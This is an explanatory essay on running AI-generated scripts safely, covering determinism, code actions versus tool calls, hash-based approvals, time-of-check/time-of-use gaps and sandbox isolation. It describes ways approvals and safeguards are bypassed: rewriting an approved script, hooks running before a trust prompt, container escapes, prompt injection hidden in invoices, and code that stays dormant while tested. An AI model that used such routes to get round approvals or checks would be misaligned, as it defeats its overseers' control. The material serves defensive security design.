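The definition of determinism is useful for scripts because only a few conditions in the environment matter, and the user can hold most of them fixed. If "environment" meant the state of the entire world, almost any process would be deterministic. This control is the practical difference between a script and a hosted model. As Thinking Machines Lab points out, a server gives the same outputs when it receives exactly the same set of simultaneous requests, but no individual user controls what everyone else is asking.

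The table lists the usual reasons a saved script gives a different result on a later run, with an example of each from the invoice task.

| Source of variation | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | The script marks invoices as overdue by comparing them with today's date | Pass the date to the script as an input |
| Random numbers | The script picks 20 rows for a spot check | Set the seed and record it |
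| Network reads | The script converts currencies at a rate from a website | Download the rates once and read the saved copy |
| Concurrency | Several processes read PDFs at once and add rows as they finish | Sort the rows before writing or adding them up |
| Unpinned libraries | An update to the PDF library changes the order of the extracted text | Record exact versions and install only those |
| Hardware | Text recognition rounds differently on another processor and reads a blurred 8 as a 3 | Use the same type of machine, or compare results after a move |

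Most of these remedies take something the script would otherwise read from its environment and make it an explicit input. None is difficult, but a model may not apply them unless the user asks, because a script that reads today's date works on the day the agent tests it.

A script can also change its own environment. If the invoice script adds rows to the end of an existing spreadsheet, the first run leaves 400 rows and the second leaves 800. The script is still deterministic, because the second run started with a different file. Programmers avoid the problem by making operations idempotent, so that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Here the script could create a new spreadsheet on every run. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* gives the same advice for programs that call outside services, where a repeated run might otherwise send a second payment.

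### Programs that call a model

If the script sends the text of each invoice to a hosted model and records the supplier name it returns, the random draw now happens during execution. The result is *E*(*c*, *x*, *r*, *e*), where *r* is the model's replies, and the script repeats its output only if it gets the same *r*.

The simplest remedy is to save each reply next to its invoice on the first run and read the saved reply from then on. Another is to run an open model in a deterministic mode with a fixed seed. Using a neural network doesn't by itself make the output vary. The text recognition that the revised invoice script uses for scanned pages normally relies on one too, but it normally gives the same text for the same image because it runs on the laptop, makes no random choices and doesn't batch its input with other users' requests.

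A third option is to accept some variation and check the results. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that whether two runs produce identical text is the wrong question to start from. They define a function π that keeps only the properties that later steps use, and call two results *y* and *y*′ equivalent if

π(*y*) = π(*y*′).

For the spreadsheet, π would keep the supplier, date, number and total, so two runs that word a comment differently would count as the same. In their design, nothing downstream may use a result until it passes a fixed check at the end. They cite Compiled AI, where the model's work ends before the program goes into service, as the limiting case.

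The check catches only errors that violate its conditions, and Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that it may accept results that aren't equivalent. A rule that every total must be a positive number accepts both 1,250.00 and 1,520.00. To catch the wrong one, the script would have to compare the total with another value, such as the sum of the invoice's line items.

### Errors that lead to a new program

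The invoice agent wrote two scripts. The first produced 388 rows and reported 12 files without text, and the model then drew a second script from a distribution that depended on that report:

*c*₂ ~ *P*(*c* | prompt, *c*₁, *y*₁).

Each script is deterministic, but the whole run isn't, because the model randomly samples new output after every error. A different first script might have crashed on the scanned files or skipped them silently, and the agent would then have continued differently. Mandl and colleagues cite research in which repeated agent runs diverged early, although their final results did not necessarily differ.

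The second script also replaced the rule that had already worked for the other 388 invoices, and it may not read them the same way. The bookkeeper could have the agent compare the two spreadsheets, or have the second script process only the 12 scanned files.

Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes a case in which such a rewrite went wrong. Vendetect, the security company's tool for finding copied code, crashed on a developer's Mac. The developer turned to Claude, which attributed the crash to a function that calls itself repeatedly, rewrote the function and submitted the change. Vendetect stopped crashing, but its output was now empty. The original function was correct, and the crash came from the environment. The developer's project contained two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, and a Mac's file system treats such names as the same by default. This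 caused an error in Git, the version-control program that Vendetect relies on. The reviewer found the damage by looking at the output and running the tests.

When the agent stops, the last script is a fixed program again, but it reproduces the result only if it made every change. If the agent also corrected a few cells by hand, rerunning the script will undo those corrections.

### Deterministic, correct, safe and predictable

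A deterministic program can produce the same wrong result every time. If a supplier writes one thousand two hundred euros as 1.200,00, a script that treats the full stop as a decimal point will record €1.20 on every run. Qin and colleagues note that their definition of determinism for models also allows a system to produce wrong tokens, as long as it always produces the same ones.

Trail of Bits rejects the popular comparison between language models and compilers because a compiler is deterministic and preserves the meaning of the program, whereas a model guarantees neither. Some developers use the comparison to predict that people will soon stop reading code, just as most of them stopped reading the machine instructions that compilers produce. The company's own example suggests that preserving meaning matters more than determinism. It asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to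 translate a one-line C function, which adds 1 to a whole number, into Python. All three gave the same answer, which changed the function's meaning, so making the models perfectly repeatable would not have helped. In C, the result is undefined if the number is already the largest that fits, while Python produces a larger number.

Determinism doesn't make a program safe either. A script that deletes the original invoices after reading them will do so on every run.

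Someone who knows every line of a program may also still be unable to say what it will do. The standard proof goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936 and concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program *H* always solved this problem correctly. A programmer could then write a program *D* that takes any program *p*, uses *H* to find out whether *p* stops when it receives its own source code as input, and does the opposite. If *H* outputs "stops", *D* loops forever, and if *H* outputs "runs forever", *D* stops. When *D* runs on its own source code, whatever *H* outputs about *D* is wrong, so *H* cannot exist.

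The same limit applies to questions a bookkeeper would care about, such as whether a script will ever delete the archive folder. For any program *q* that cannot touch that folder, we can build a new program that runs *q* and then deletes the folder. The new program deletes the folder if and only if *q* stops. A checker that could always predict whether a program will delete the folder would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

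This rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program, but not one that gives the right answer for most ordinary scripts and rejects the rest. A loop that opens 400 files and writes one spreadsheet is easy to analyse, and the harness can stop any script that runs for more than ten minutes, whether or not it would have finished. Trail of Bits similarly says that these limits mean only that "we can't automatically prove every program correct".

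Determinism also makes it possible to predict what a program will do without analysing it, by running it first on a copy of its environment. If the copy matches the original in everything the program reads, the real run will do exactly what the trial did. This works well for honest mistakes but is less reliable against an attacker, whose program could check for signs of a trial, such as an unfamiliar user name, and do nothing harmful while they are present.

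### Code actions and separate tool calls

An agent can handle the invoices by making one tool call per file and copying the details into the spreadsheet itself. Alternatively, it can use a code action, in which the model writes a program and the harness runs it. CodeAct, a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, made an early case for code actions. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeAct found up to 20% higher task success with 30% fewer turns on tasks that needed several tools.

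Companies adopted the idea in the autumn of 2025, largely to deal with the growth of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An agent with many MCP connections may have to process hundreds of thousands of tokens of tool descriptions before it reads the user's request. In September, Varda and Pai described in *Code Mode* how the internet company Cloudflare turns the tools into functions that a program can call, and gives the model a single tool that runs programs. They argue that this works better because models were trained on code from millions of real projects, but on only a small set of artificial tool calls. The programs have no internet access and never receive the passwords for the services they use.

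Two months later, Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* described a similar design. In its example, the agent copies the transcript of a sales meeting from Google Drive into a customer database. With separate calls, the model has to read the transcript and then write it out again. This could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting, and the model may make mistakes in copying. With code, the text goes directly from one service to the other. The invoice script has the same advantage, since the text of the 397 invoices that the model didn't sample never has to leave the laptop.

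The reported savings are large, but they mix two effects:

- **Loading fewer tool descriptions.** Anthropic's best-known figure, a fall from 150,000 tokens to 2,000 (98.7%), comes from an example in which the agent reads only the descriptions it needs. Carey, in *Code Mode*, a 2026 sequel to the Cloudflare post, reports a saving of 99.9%, because two tools and about 1,000 tokens now cover the company's more than 2,500 operations. Describing each operation separately would take 1.17 million tokens, which is more than the leading models could accept at the time, so nobody would have used the version in the comparison.
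- **Keeping intermediate results away from the model.** Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives a figure for this effect. On complex research tasks, average use fell from 43,588 tokens to 27,297, or 37%. Accuracy rose slightly, for example from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information.

An agent doesn't need code for the first effect. Anthropic also offers a search tool that finds relevant descriptions on demand, and in one setup it reduced the starting load from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. The 37% is therefore a better guide to what code itself saves, although the amount depends on the task. In another of Anthropic's examples, a program checks the travel expenses of 20 employees against their budgets. It processes more than 2,000 expense lines and gives the model only the names and amounts of the two or three people who overspent.

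All these figures come from companies that sell the feature. Patel and colleagues at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers compared the two methods on 309 tasks with 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Code did as well or better for 11 models, and GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 72.2% to 82.8%. The other three did so much worse with code that the average across all 14 fell slightly, from 78.6% to 77.0%. Those three often wrote the characters "\n" where a line break belonged, so any script longer than one line failed. The newer models did not have this problem.

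The difference was greatest when a task needed many calls at once. When Claude Sonnet 5 made calls separately, it made every required call in tasks of up to 70 calls, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls, and it failed every time at 100. When it wrote a program instead, it succeeded every time at 100. GPT-5.6 Sol could make 100 separate calls, so not all models have this limit. Code used more tokens than separate calls for small tasks and fewer above about 26 calls. The tools in these tests were dummies that only returned their own arguments, so the tests measured how well models write calls but not how well their programs handle unexpected data.

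Separate calls have an advantage when data is surprising, because the model receives each result before it chooses the next step, while a program follows the rule its author chose beforehand. OpenAI recommends programs for predictable steps such as filtering and adding up, and direct calls where each result needs fresh judgement. It also recommends direct calls by default for actions that change data or need approval. Anthropic adds that a drawback of code is that somebody has to provide and maintain a secure place to run it.

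### Four hundred samples or one

Suppose the agent reads the invoices one at a time, with a new sample from the model for each, and gets each one right with a probability of 99.5%. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 400 rows are right is

0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135,

or 13.5%. The average spreadsheet has two wrong rows.

With a script, the model chooses the rule for reading invoices once. If that rule has a 99.5% chance of being right, so does the whole spreadsheet. That figure is too generous to the script, because a rule that works for hundreds of layouts is harder to get right than a single invoice. But the script is still more likely to produce a perfect spreadsheet as long as its rule has more than a 13.5% chance of being right.

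Using a script doesn't necessarily lower the average number of wrong rows. If a faulty script gets every row wrong, the average is 0.005 × 400 = 2, the same as with separate samples. But separate samples usually leave a few scattered mistakes, whereas the script usually makes none and occasionally makes 400.

Both descriptions are too simple. Errors in separate samples cluster, as other agent failures do, so the chance of a perfect spreadsheet is somewhat higher than 13.5%. A faulty script rarely gets every invoice wrong and more often fails on one group, such as credit notes or invoices in a foreign currency.

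Repeated mistakes are easier to find and correct. If a script gets all 400 rows wrong, checking any one row reveals the mistake, and correcting the script and rerunning it fixes every row. If only two of the 400 rows are wrong, a check of 20 random rows has about a 10% chance of including either of them, and correcting one does not fix the other. If a script fails on 12 invoices with an unusual layout, the same check has about a 46% chance of finding the problem.

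## Checking and approving a program before it runs

Anyone can inspect a saved script before it runs, whereas nobody can inspect output that a model has yet to produce. If the inspection finds nothing wrong, it seems that the bookkeeper could run the script every month without inspecting it again. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The script's text doesn't change after the check.
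2. The check covers that text.
3. A later run uses the same text, inputs and execution environment.
4. Therefore, the result of the check also holds for the later run.

The argument is valid for a deterministic program. If the check shows that the result *y* = *E*(*c*, *x*, *e*) has some property, such as leaving all 400 PDFs in place, the result of a later run with the same *c*, *x* and *e* has it too. But taken literally, the third premise makes the conclusion nearly useless, because the reason to keep the script is to run it on next month's invoices, and a run that meets the premise can only reproduce a spreadsheet that the bookkeeper already has.

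A useful approval therefore has to cover inputs that nobody has seen yet. It has the form

for every *x*: if *P*(*x*), then *Q*(*E*(*c*, *x*, *e*)),

where *P* is a condition on the input and *Q* is what the bookkeeper wants from the result. Here *P* might be that every PDF contains readable text and gives its amounts in euros, and *Q* that the spreadsheet has one correct row per invoice. In principle, somebody can establish the whole statement once. Whether *P* is true of a particular batch of invoices is a new question every month.

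In the system Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot built for *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026), a model receives a description of a table, but not its rows, and writes a short program that the user's software stores and reruns on later files. In their example, the program uses a table of 10,000 collisions between aircraft and wildlife to rank species by the cost of the damage. Before each run, the software checks that the new file has the two columns the program needs, and it stops the run if either has been renamed. If next year's file gives costs in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the check passes and every total is 1,000 times too small, as Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge. A stricter check could also compare the average cost with last year's, which would catch this change but not a subtle one.

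### Tying an approval to exact code

A cryptographic hash function computes a short fingerprint, or digest, from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the script produces a completely different digest, and security designs rely on nobody being able to construct two different files with the same digest. The harness can store the script's digest with the bookkeeper's approval, compute it again before each run, and block the run if the digests differ.

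Approving a command line does not ensure that the script it runs stays the same. GitLab's database of security advisories describes a fault of this kind that the developers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, fixed in March 2026. A caller could get approval for the command `sh ./script.sh`, rewrite the script, and run the new contents, because the command had not changed. The fix ties the approval to a snapshot of the script. The first version, on 7 March, covered shell scripts and a few other kinds, but a review the next day found that it did not cover scripts for Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript. The complete fix followed on 9 March. To tie an approval to the right file, a harness has to identify which part of a command names the script, for every program that can run one.

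Standing approvals, which let a command run again without a new prompt, have a similar weakness. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) reports that in Codex and Claude Code these approvals match only the text of the command. If the bookkeeper permanently allows `python invoices.py`, the permission also covers whatever the agent later writes into that file.

A matching digest shows only that the code is the same code somebody approved. A digital signature adds evidence of who published it, but neither shows what the code does. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) observes that the signature on a software package also covers any hidden routine inside it. Such a routine can stay dormant during testing. Signing individual tool calls has the same limit. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, notes that a call the agent makes because of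 a prompt injection passes through the same software as a legitimate one and gets an equally valid signature.

The script's digest also doesn't cover the libraries that the script loads. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) addresses this for outside tools by giving each tool a signed record that contains a hash of its definition, its version, and a hash of its dependencies (the other software it needs). Before every call, the agent's software verifies the signature, compares the current definition with the approved one, checks the dependencies against known good hashes, and refuses any version older than the last. The version check is needed because an old release may have a known security hole and still carry a valid signature.

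Hashing works only for things the user has a copy of. Anthropic notes that a user can read a locally installed tool and pin its version, whereas the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after the user approves it. If the invoice script fetches exchange rates from a website, the digest covers the code that sends the request but not the rates that come back.

### Files behind the approved file

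Many programs read other files that determine what they do. The invoice script might take each supplier's date format from a settings file. Editing that file could change every date in the spreadsheet without changing the script's digest.

Hossen measured how often such changes happen in 20 ordinary public software projects where an approvable file, usually a list of steps for publishing or installing software, leads to other files. Across these projects, 542 recorded changes (commits) altered at least one file that the run reads. In 296 of these, or 54.6%, the approved file stayed the same, so a check of its digest would not have detected the change. One project accounts for 130 of the 296 cases, and without it the share is 43.6%. Hossen chose only projects that spread their instructions over several files, so the figure doesn't apply to self-contained scripts.

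None of these changes was an attack, but an attacker could make changes in the same way. In a copy of one project, Hossen changed one line in a settings file, reducing the number of approvers required for a high-risk change from one to zero. The approved file was unchanged, so it still passed its digest check.

Hossen proposes approving a set of files. The authority set *A* is every project file the run is configured to read. An approval covers some set *S*, and the harness stores a combined digest of the files in *S*. The approval is sound if *S* contains all of *A*, and exact if *S* = *A*. Approving a snapshot of the whole project is always sound, but any edit to any file ends the approval. An exact approval would have required a new decision for about one commit in ten.

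Finding out what belongs to *A* is the difficult part. In June 2026, Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code, running GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, to choose the files and compute the digest. The agents computed it correctly in 61 of 62 runs, and their sets included every necessary file in 59. But for one project that sets up cloud servers, Claude Code chose four different sets in eight runs from the same starting point, two of which left out all 42 files that describe the servers. Approvals based on those two sets looked just like the others, so anyone relying on them could have missed a change to any of the 42 files.

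Hossen therefore recommends that the harness compute the digest itself and treat the agent's list as a proposal. The harness can check the list against the tool's own record of what it reads, or include whole folders. For the bookkeeper, it is easiest to keep the script, its settings and a list of exact library versions in one folder, and to approve that folder. The invoices should be kept elsewhere, since they change every month.

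### What each kind of check can find

Once the approval covers the right files, its value depends on what the check revealed about them. The table shows the usual kinds of check, with examples from the invoice task.

| Check | How it works | An error it can find | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Tests whether the text follows the language's grammar | A missing bracket | Anything wrong in a grammatical program |
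| Type check | Tests whether each operation receives the right kind of value | Adding the text "1,250.00" to a number | Reading the total from the wrong line |
| Static analysis | Searches the code for dangerous patterns without running it | Inserting a supplier's name into a shell command | Deleting a folder whose name comes from a settings file |
| Tests | Run the program on inputs with known answers | Recording 1.200,00 as €1.20 | A mistake on a layout that no test includes |
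| Trial run | Runs the program on a copy of its environment and records the effects | Deleting the original invoices | An action that starts only after a certain date |

A simple static analyser looks for risky calls, such as one that starts a shell. A more thorough analyser traces data, such as a supplier's name in a PDF, from where it enters the program to where it could do harm, such as a shell command. Both have trouble with programs that decide what to call while running. A Python script can assemble a function's name from pieces of text, and an analyser that can't work out the name has to reject the script or let it through. Since no checker can be right about every program, a strict one rejects some harmless scripts and a lenient one accepts some harmful ones. Lists of forbidden commands are especially easy to evade, as Rashidi's survey shows, because a program can usually get the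 same effect in a way that isn't on the list.

Parsing and static analysis can check every possible input for the errors they look for, while a test covers only its own input. Suppose the script misreads 3% of invoices, and the bookkeeper tests it on *n* randomly chosen invoices. The probability that no test reveals the mistake is 0.97ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 99. The expected answers also need an independent source, because if the model that wrote the script produces them too, it may misread the same dates in both.

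This calculation applies only to accidental mistakes, since an attacker can design a harmful routine to stay dormant during tests.

Because each check misses different errors, designers usually combine them. In Maloyan's design, software parses an agent's code and searches it for system calls, network use and file access. If the estimated risk is high, a person must approve the code, or the system refuses it. The code then runs in a container with limits on time, memory and network use, and another check examines the output before the agent receives it. These steps add 0.3 to 0.8 seconds when the container starts from scratch, which Maloyan considers comparable to the time a model takes to write the code.

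Maloyan reports that the security module containing this design reduced the average success rate of attacks from 53.7% to 12.4%. The module has five other defences, including a fixed table of permitted tool calls, so the result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from checking the code.

### Compiled AI

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests generating a program once, checking it thoroughly and then running it many times. The lead authors have a commercial interest in the results because they work at XY.AI Labs, which develops this approach.

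In their system, the user describes a task in a structured file. Software then selects ready-made templates and modules for routine work such as database access, and adds rules such as those on medical privacy. The model writes only the part specific to the task, in functions of 20 to 50 lines. The assembled program has to pass four stages:

1. The security stage uses static analysis to look for weaknesses such as exposed passwords and commands built from untrusted text.
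2. The syntax stage parses the code and checks its types and style.
3. The execution stage runs the program in a sandbox on test inputs, to see whether it finishes, handles errors and returns output in the right format.
4. The accuracy stage compares the output with known correct answers.

If the program fails a stage, the model receives the errors and writes a new version. Once a program passes, it goes into service and its code determines every step. It calls a model only for steps that need one, such as interpreting a doctor's note.

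In the first experiment, a system using Claude Opus 4.5 had to choose the right function and extract its arguments from a written request. It completed 384 of 400 tasks (96%). In the other 16, the program passed the syntax and execution stages but returned wrong values, which only the accuracy stage detected. Without known answers to compare against, all 16 programs would have gone into service and failed without any error message.

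Trooskens and colleagues report 100% reliability for the programs that passed. This figure largely follows from determinism and is weak evidence of how the programs would handle new inputs.

Generating a program took 9,600 tokens, and running it took none. Calling the model directly took 552 tokens each time. The two approaches therefore cost the same after

*n* = 9,600 / 552 ≈ 17

uses. At 1,000 uses, the program needs about 57 times fewer tokens, but a program that runs only once needs 17 times more. It is also much faster, with a typical run taking 4.5 milliseconds instead of two seconds.

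The researchers tested the code-safety check separately on 20 programs with known vulnerabilities and 20 harmless ones. It flagged 15 of the vulnerable programs, a recall of 75%, and none of the harmless ones. Because the samples were small, the 95% confidence interval for the recall is about 51% to 91%, and a false-alarm rate as high as 14% is also compatible with the result. The check looks only for certain kinds of weakness, such as unsafe database queries. A script that deliberately deletes the archive folder has none of these, so even a recall of 100% wouldn't show that a script is safe to run on the bookkeeper's laptop.

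### Fixed rules on real invoices

The second experiment resembles the bookkeeper's task. Trooskens and colleagues used 5,680 invoices from hundreds of suppliers, many with poorly recognised text. One version extracted the data with fixed text patterns, and another used a fixed program that called a model to read the fields, with the prompt, output format and conditions for each call set in advance. The table compares both with asking the model directly. Key fields, which include the invoice number, date and total, had to match exactly.

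| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns, no model | 20.3% | 59.7% |
| Fixed program with bounded model calls | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Direct model call for each invoice | 80.0% | 74.5% |

The fixed patterns did worst on customer names (10.1%) and amounts of money (9.2%), which a program can locate only by using the meaning of the surrounding words. One set of patterns almost certainly won't work for the bookkeeper's script if it has to handle hundreds of unfamiliar suppliers. Patterns are more likely to work if most invoices come from a few regular suppliers. Pawlak and colleagues recommend stored programs for documents that share a layout, such as one supplier's invoices, so the bookkeeper could have a separate rule for each regular supplier.

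Bounded model calls raise accuracy by about 60 percentage points, but they weaken the argument for checking a program only once, before it runs. A reviewer can approve the prompt and the output format in advance, but not the replies. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that a format check doesn't catch a wrong value in the right format. Their claim that the approach practically eliminates attacks through prompts, because the model no longer takes part in execution, is true only of the first experiment. In the second, the model reads the text of every invoice, including any instructions a supplier has hidden there. The fixed output format limits the damage. A hidden instruction could change the total in one row, but it couldn't start a shell command unless the surrounding program runs text from the model's reply.

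### The gap between check and use

A check can also fail because something changes just after it, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Suppose the harness computes the digest of `invoices.py` and finds that it matches the approval. If another process replaces the file before Python opens it, Python runs code that nobody approved. The other process need not be malicious. It could be a program that synchronises folders between two computers.

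*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the problem arises because a file name is not a permanent reference to one file. Anyone with enough access to the folder can point the name at something else. The standard remedy is to choose the exact object first, then use it for both the check and the action. For the invoice script, the harness would copy the file to a place where no other process can write, compute the copy's digest and run that copy. Keeping the original file open isn't enough, because another process could still change its contents.

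Agents make the problem worse because the model's processing adds a delay between tool calls. An agent may read a supplier's bank details in one call and make the payment in another, and the details may change in between. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces TOCTOU-Bench, a benchmark for such cases with 66 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, each with at least two tool calls. The researchers judged by hand that 56 of the tasks could go wrong if something changed between calls.

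They tried three defences with GPT-4o, now an old model:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later had little effect. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for risky pairs of tool calls and stopped the agent when it found one. It detected only 14% of the vulnerable plans, probably because it considered the descriptions of the tools but not the user's request.
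- Merging two calls into one tool removed the model's thinking time between them.

With all three defences, the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of runs with a flaw fell from 12% to 8%. With 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which could be chance. The 12% is surprisingly low given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. It may count only the flaws that the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. Lilienthal and Hong counted opportunities for attack but did not carry out any attacks.

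The clearer result is the shorter gap between the two calls, which makes an accidental change between them much less likely. But 0.08 seconds is still long enough for a program to replace a file. Merging calls also prevents the model from checking the first result before the second step runs.

Web pages have the same problem, and they can't be copied to a safe place first. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents that operate a browser and found the weakness in all of them. On the Forbes home page, for instance, an advertisement can appear over the spot that an agent is about to click. Their defence monitors the page while the model is choosing an action and cancels the action if anything relevant changes. This reduces the gap between check and action from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but can't eliminate it because the page keeps running. Only the website could close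 the gap completely, for example by rejecting an order if the price is no longer below a stated limit.

### Project settings that ran before approval

Claude Code had several faults in which the harness acted before the user had approved anything. When a user first opens a folder, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. The folder can contain a settings file that defines hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at certain moments. Claude Code used to read these settings at startup, before it asked the question. An attacker could therefore put a hook in a shared project, and the command would run on the computer of anyone who opened the project in Claude Code, even if they then declined to trust it. Anthropic received three reports of code running too early in this way between mid-2025 and January 2026.

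The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists two such faults. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes how Claude Code could run a project's code before the user accepted the trust prompt, which Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.111. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852* describes a fault, fixed in version 2.0.65, that let a settings file replace the address of Anthropic's server with the attacker's, without requiring any code in the project. Claude Code then sent its first requests there before asking about trust, and these could include the user's API key, a secret code that gives access to a paid Anthropic account.

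Rashidi compares the first fault to a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which an action can happen before the check that should control it. Hashing the settings file or shortening the gap would not have helped here, because the harness used the file before there was any approval to compare it with. Anthropic instead corrected the order, so Claude Code now interprets and runs a project's settings only after the user accepts the prompt.

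Hossen describes a fault in the code editor Cursor. Once a user had approved an outside tool's entry in the settings, Cursor accepted later changes to that entry without asking again. Since version 1.3, Cursor has required new approval when an entry changes.

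## Isolation primitives and what each one separates

Any check can miss something, so developers also have to limit what a program can access while it runs. They do this with isolation primitives, basic mechanisms that separate running code from the rest of a system. Generated code usually runs inside one of five: a process sandbox, a container, gVisor, a microVM, or a language runtime such as WebAssembly.

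People call all of these "isolated". As the blog post *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) argues, the word hides large differences in where the boundary lies and how it breaks. Three questions bring the differences out:

1. What enforces the boundary?
2. What do the two sides still share?
3. What has to fail before code can cross it?

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw and three similar agents. All four enforce file access rules at the same privilege level as the code that handles input, so an attacker who takes over that code may be able to bypass the rules too. If the kernel enforces the rules instead, a script can't bypass them unless it exploits a flaw in the kernel.

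### A file request with no sandbox

Suppose the bookkeeper's script opens `invoice-017.pdf` on an ordinary Linux machine.

1. Python makes a system call that contains the file's path.
2. The kernel follows the path through the folders and compares the account with the file's permissions.
3. The kernel returns a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file.
4. Python makes further system calls to read from that descriptor, and the kernel fetches the contents from the disk.

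Linux has about 340 system calls, with tens of millions of lines of kernel code behind them. An attacker may be able to exploit a flaw in any of that code. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty Cow, a Linux flaw that let an ordinary program gain control of a piece of the system's memory by making permitted system calls with unusual timing. Each of the five primitives changes the path from program to kernel at a different point.

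### Process sandboxes

In a process sandbox, the computer's own kernel applies extra rules to one process and every process it starts. On Linux, most of these sandboxes combine several mechanisms.

Namespaces change what a process can see. The eight kinds include ones for the folder tree, the list of running processes and the network interfaces. The program bubblewrap starts other programs in new namespaces, so the bookkeeper could use it to run Python with only the invoice folder and Python's own files visible.

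Seccomp filters system calls. It can block the call that one process uses to inspect another, but it can't allow access to an invoice while blocking a tax record, because the filter receives only the memory address of the file's name. Landlock can, because a process lists the folders it needs and permanently gives up access to the rest. On macOS, Seatbelt also restricts access, using a written policy that the kernel applies to each request.

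With all the Linux mechanisms active, the request for `invoice-017.pdf` first passes the seccomp filter. The kernel then looks up the path in the process's own folder tree, checks the account's permissions and the Landlock rules, and reads the file from disk. A request for the tax records fails during the lookup because that folder tree doesn't contain them.

The host kernel enforces all of this, and the script uses that same kernel. A flaw in any system call that the filter allows could therefore give the script control over the kernel and its rules. The boundary can also fail without a kernel flaw if a rule allows too much.

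A process sandbox doesn't start a second kernel or load a disk image, so it needs little more time or memory than Python alone. Programs run unmodified unless they need something the rules forbid. For example, a PDF library that keeps temporary files in the home folder will fail until someone changes the rules to allow that location. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* acknowledges that a determined attacker could get past Seatbelt or Landlock, but considers them suitable for an agent that is mostly helpful and occasionally careless.

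### Containers

A container combines namespaces, seccomp and resource limits with an image, a packaged folder tree that holds a program and its libraries. The container has no kernel of its own, so when the invoice script inside it opens a file, the host kernel looks up the path in the container's folder tree. The kernel then reads the file from the image or, if the path belongs to a folder that the user has shared, from that folder on the host. Apart from the lookup, the request takes the same route to the disk as before.

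Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) describes containers as giving code direct access to some kernel functions and denying it others. Docker, the best-known container software, blocks 40 to 50 system calls by default and leaves about 300 available. Each available call runs the same kernel code that the host and every other container use.

A container depends on its runtime as well as the kernel. The runtime is the program that sets up the namespaces and starts the code inside them, and the standard one is runc. In January 2024, runc's developers disclosed that it left a file descriptor for a host folder open when it started a container, so code inside could reach the host's files. The kernel and its namespaces worked as designed. Three more runc vulnerabilities in 2025 allowed code in a container to write to protected locations on the host.

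Configuration can also weaken a container's isolation. Docker's "privileged" mode removes the seccomp filter and the limits on devices and administrative rights. Developers sometimes turn it on because they need one of those rights to build a second sandbox inside the container, but this removes most of the outer container's isolation.

A container does not have to boot a kernel, so most of its start-up time goes into preparing its contents. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that rebuilding an agent's prepared environment in a fresh Docker container takes from hundreds of milliseconds to seconds. A container reserves no fixed block of memory and runs nearly all Linux programs.

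### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source project that began at Google, places a second and much smaller kernel between the program and the real one. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary process that answers system calls as Linux would. A separate process, the Gofer, handles files.

1. Python makes the system call to open `invoice-017.pdf`. gVisor intercepts it and passes it to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry runs its own code for opening files. It normally has no access to the host's folders, so it sends a request to the Gofer.
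3. The Gofer asks the host kernel to open the file, and the host kernel checks permissions as usual.
4. The Gofer passes the descriptor to the Sentry, which reads the contents with system calls of its own and gives them to Python.

In gVisor, no system call goes directly from the program to the host. The Sentry reimplements about 200 system calls in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors common in C. It uses only about 70 host calls. An attacker would typically need one flaw to take over the Sentry and another to reach the host kernel from there. The Sentry has had security flaws of its own, but a newly discovered flaw in Linux's file or network code usually doesn't expose a gVisor sandbox, because the program never reaches that code directly.

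The extra layer makes system calls slower. In a benchmark published by gVisor (2021), one of the simplest system calls took 62 nanoseconds on plain Linux, or 236 with a common kernel protection against processor flaws. Under gVisor it took 830 nanoseconds with help from the processor's virtualisation features, and 6,249 with an older method of interception. If the invoice script makes 100 system calls per file, it makes 40,000 in total, and the faster method adds

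40,000 × (830 − 62) ns ≈ 0.03 seconds.

Opening a file takes longer than this test call because the request may also have to go through the Gofer. The bookkeeper would hardly notice the delay, but it would slow a busy database. gVisor's *Production guide* warns that work dominated by disk or network access slows down, while work dominated by computation, such as text recognition, loses little or no speed.

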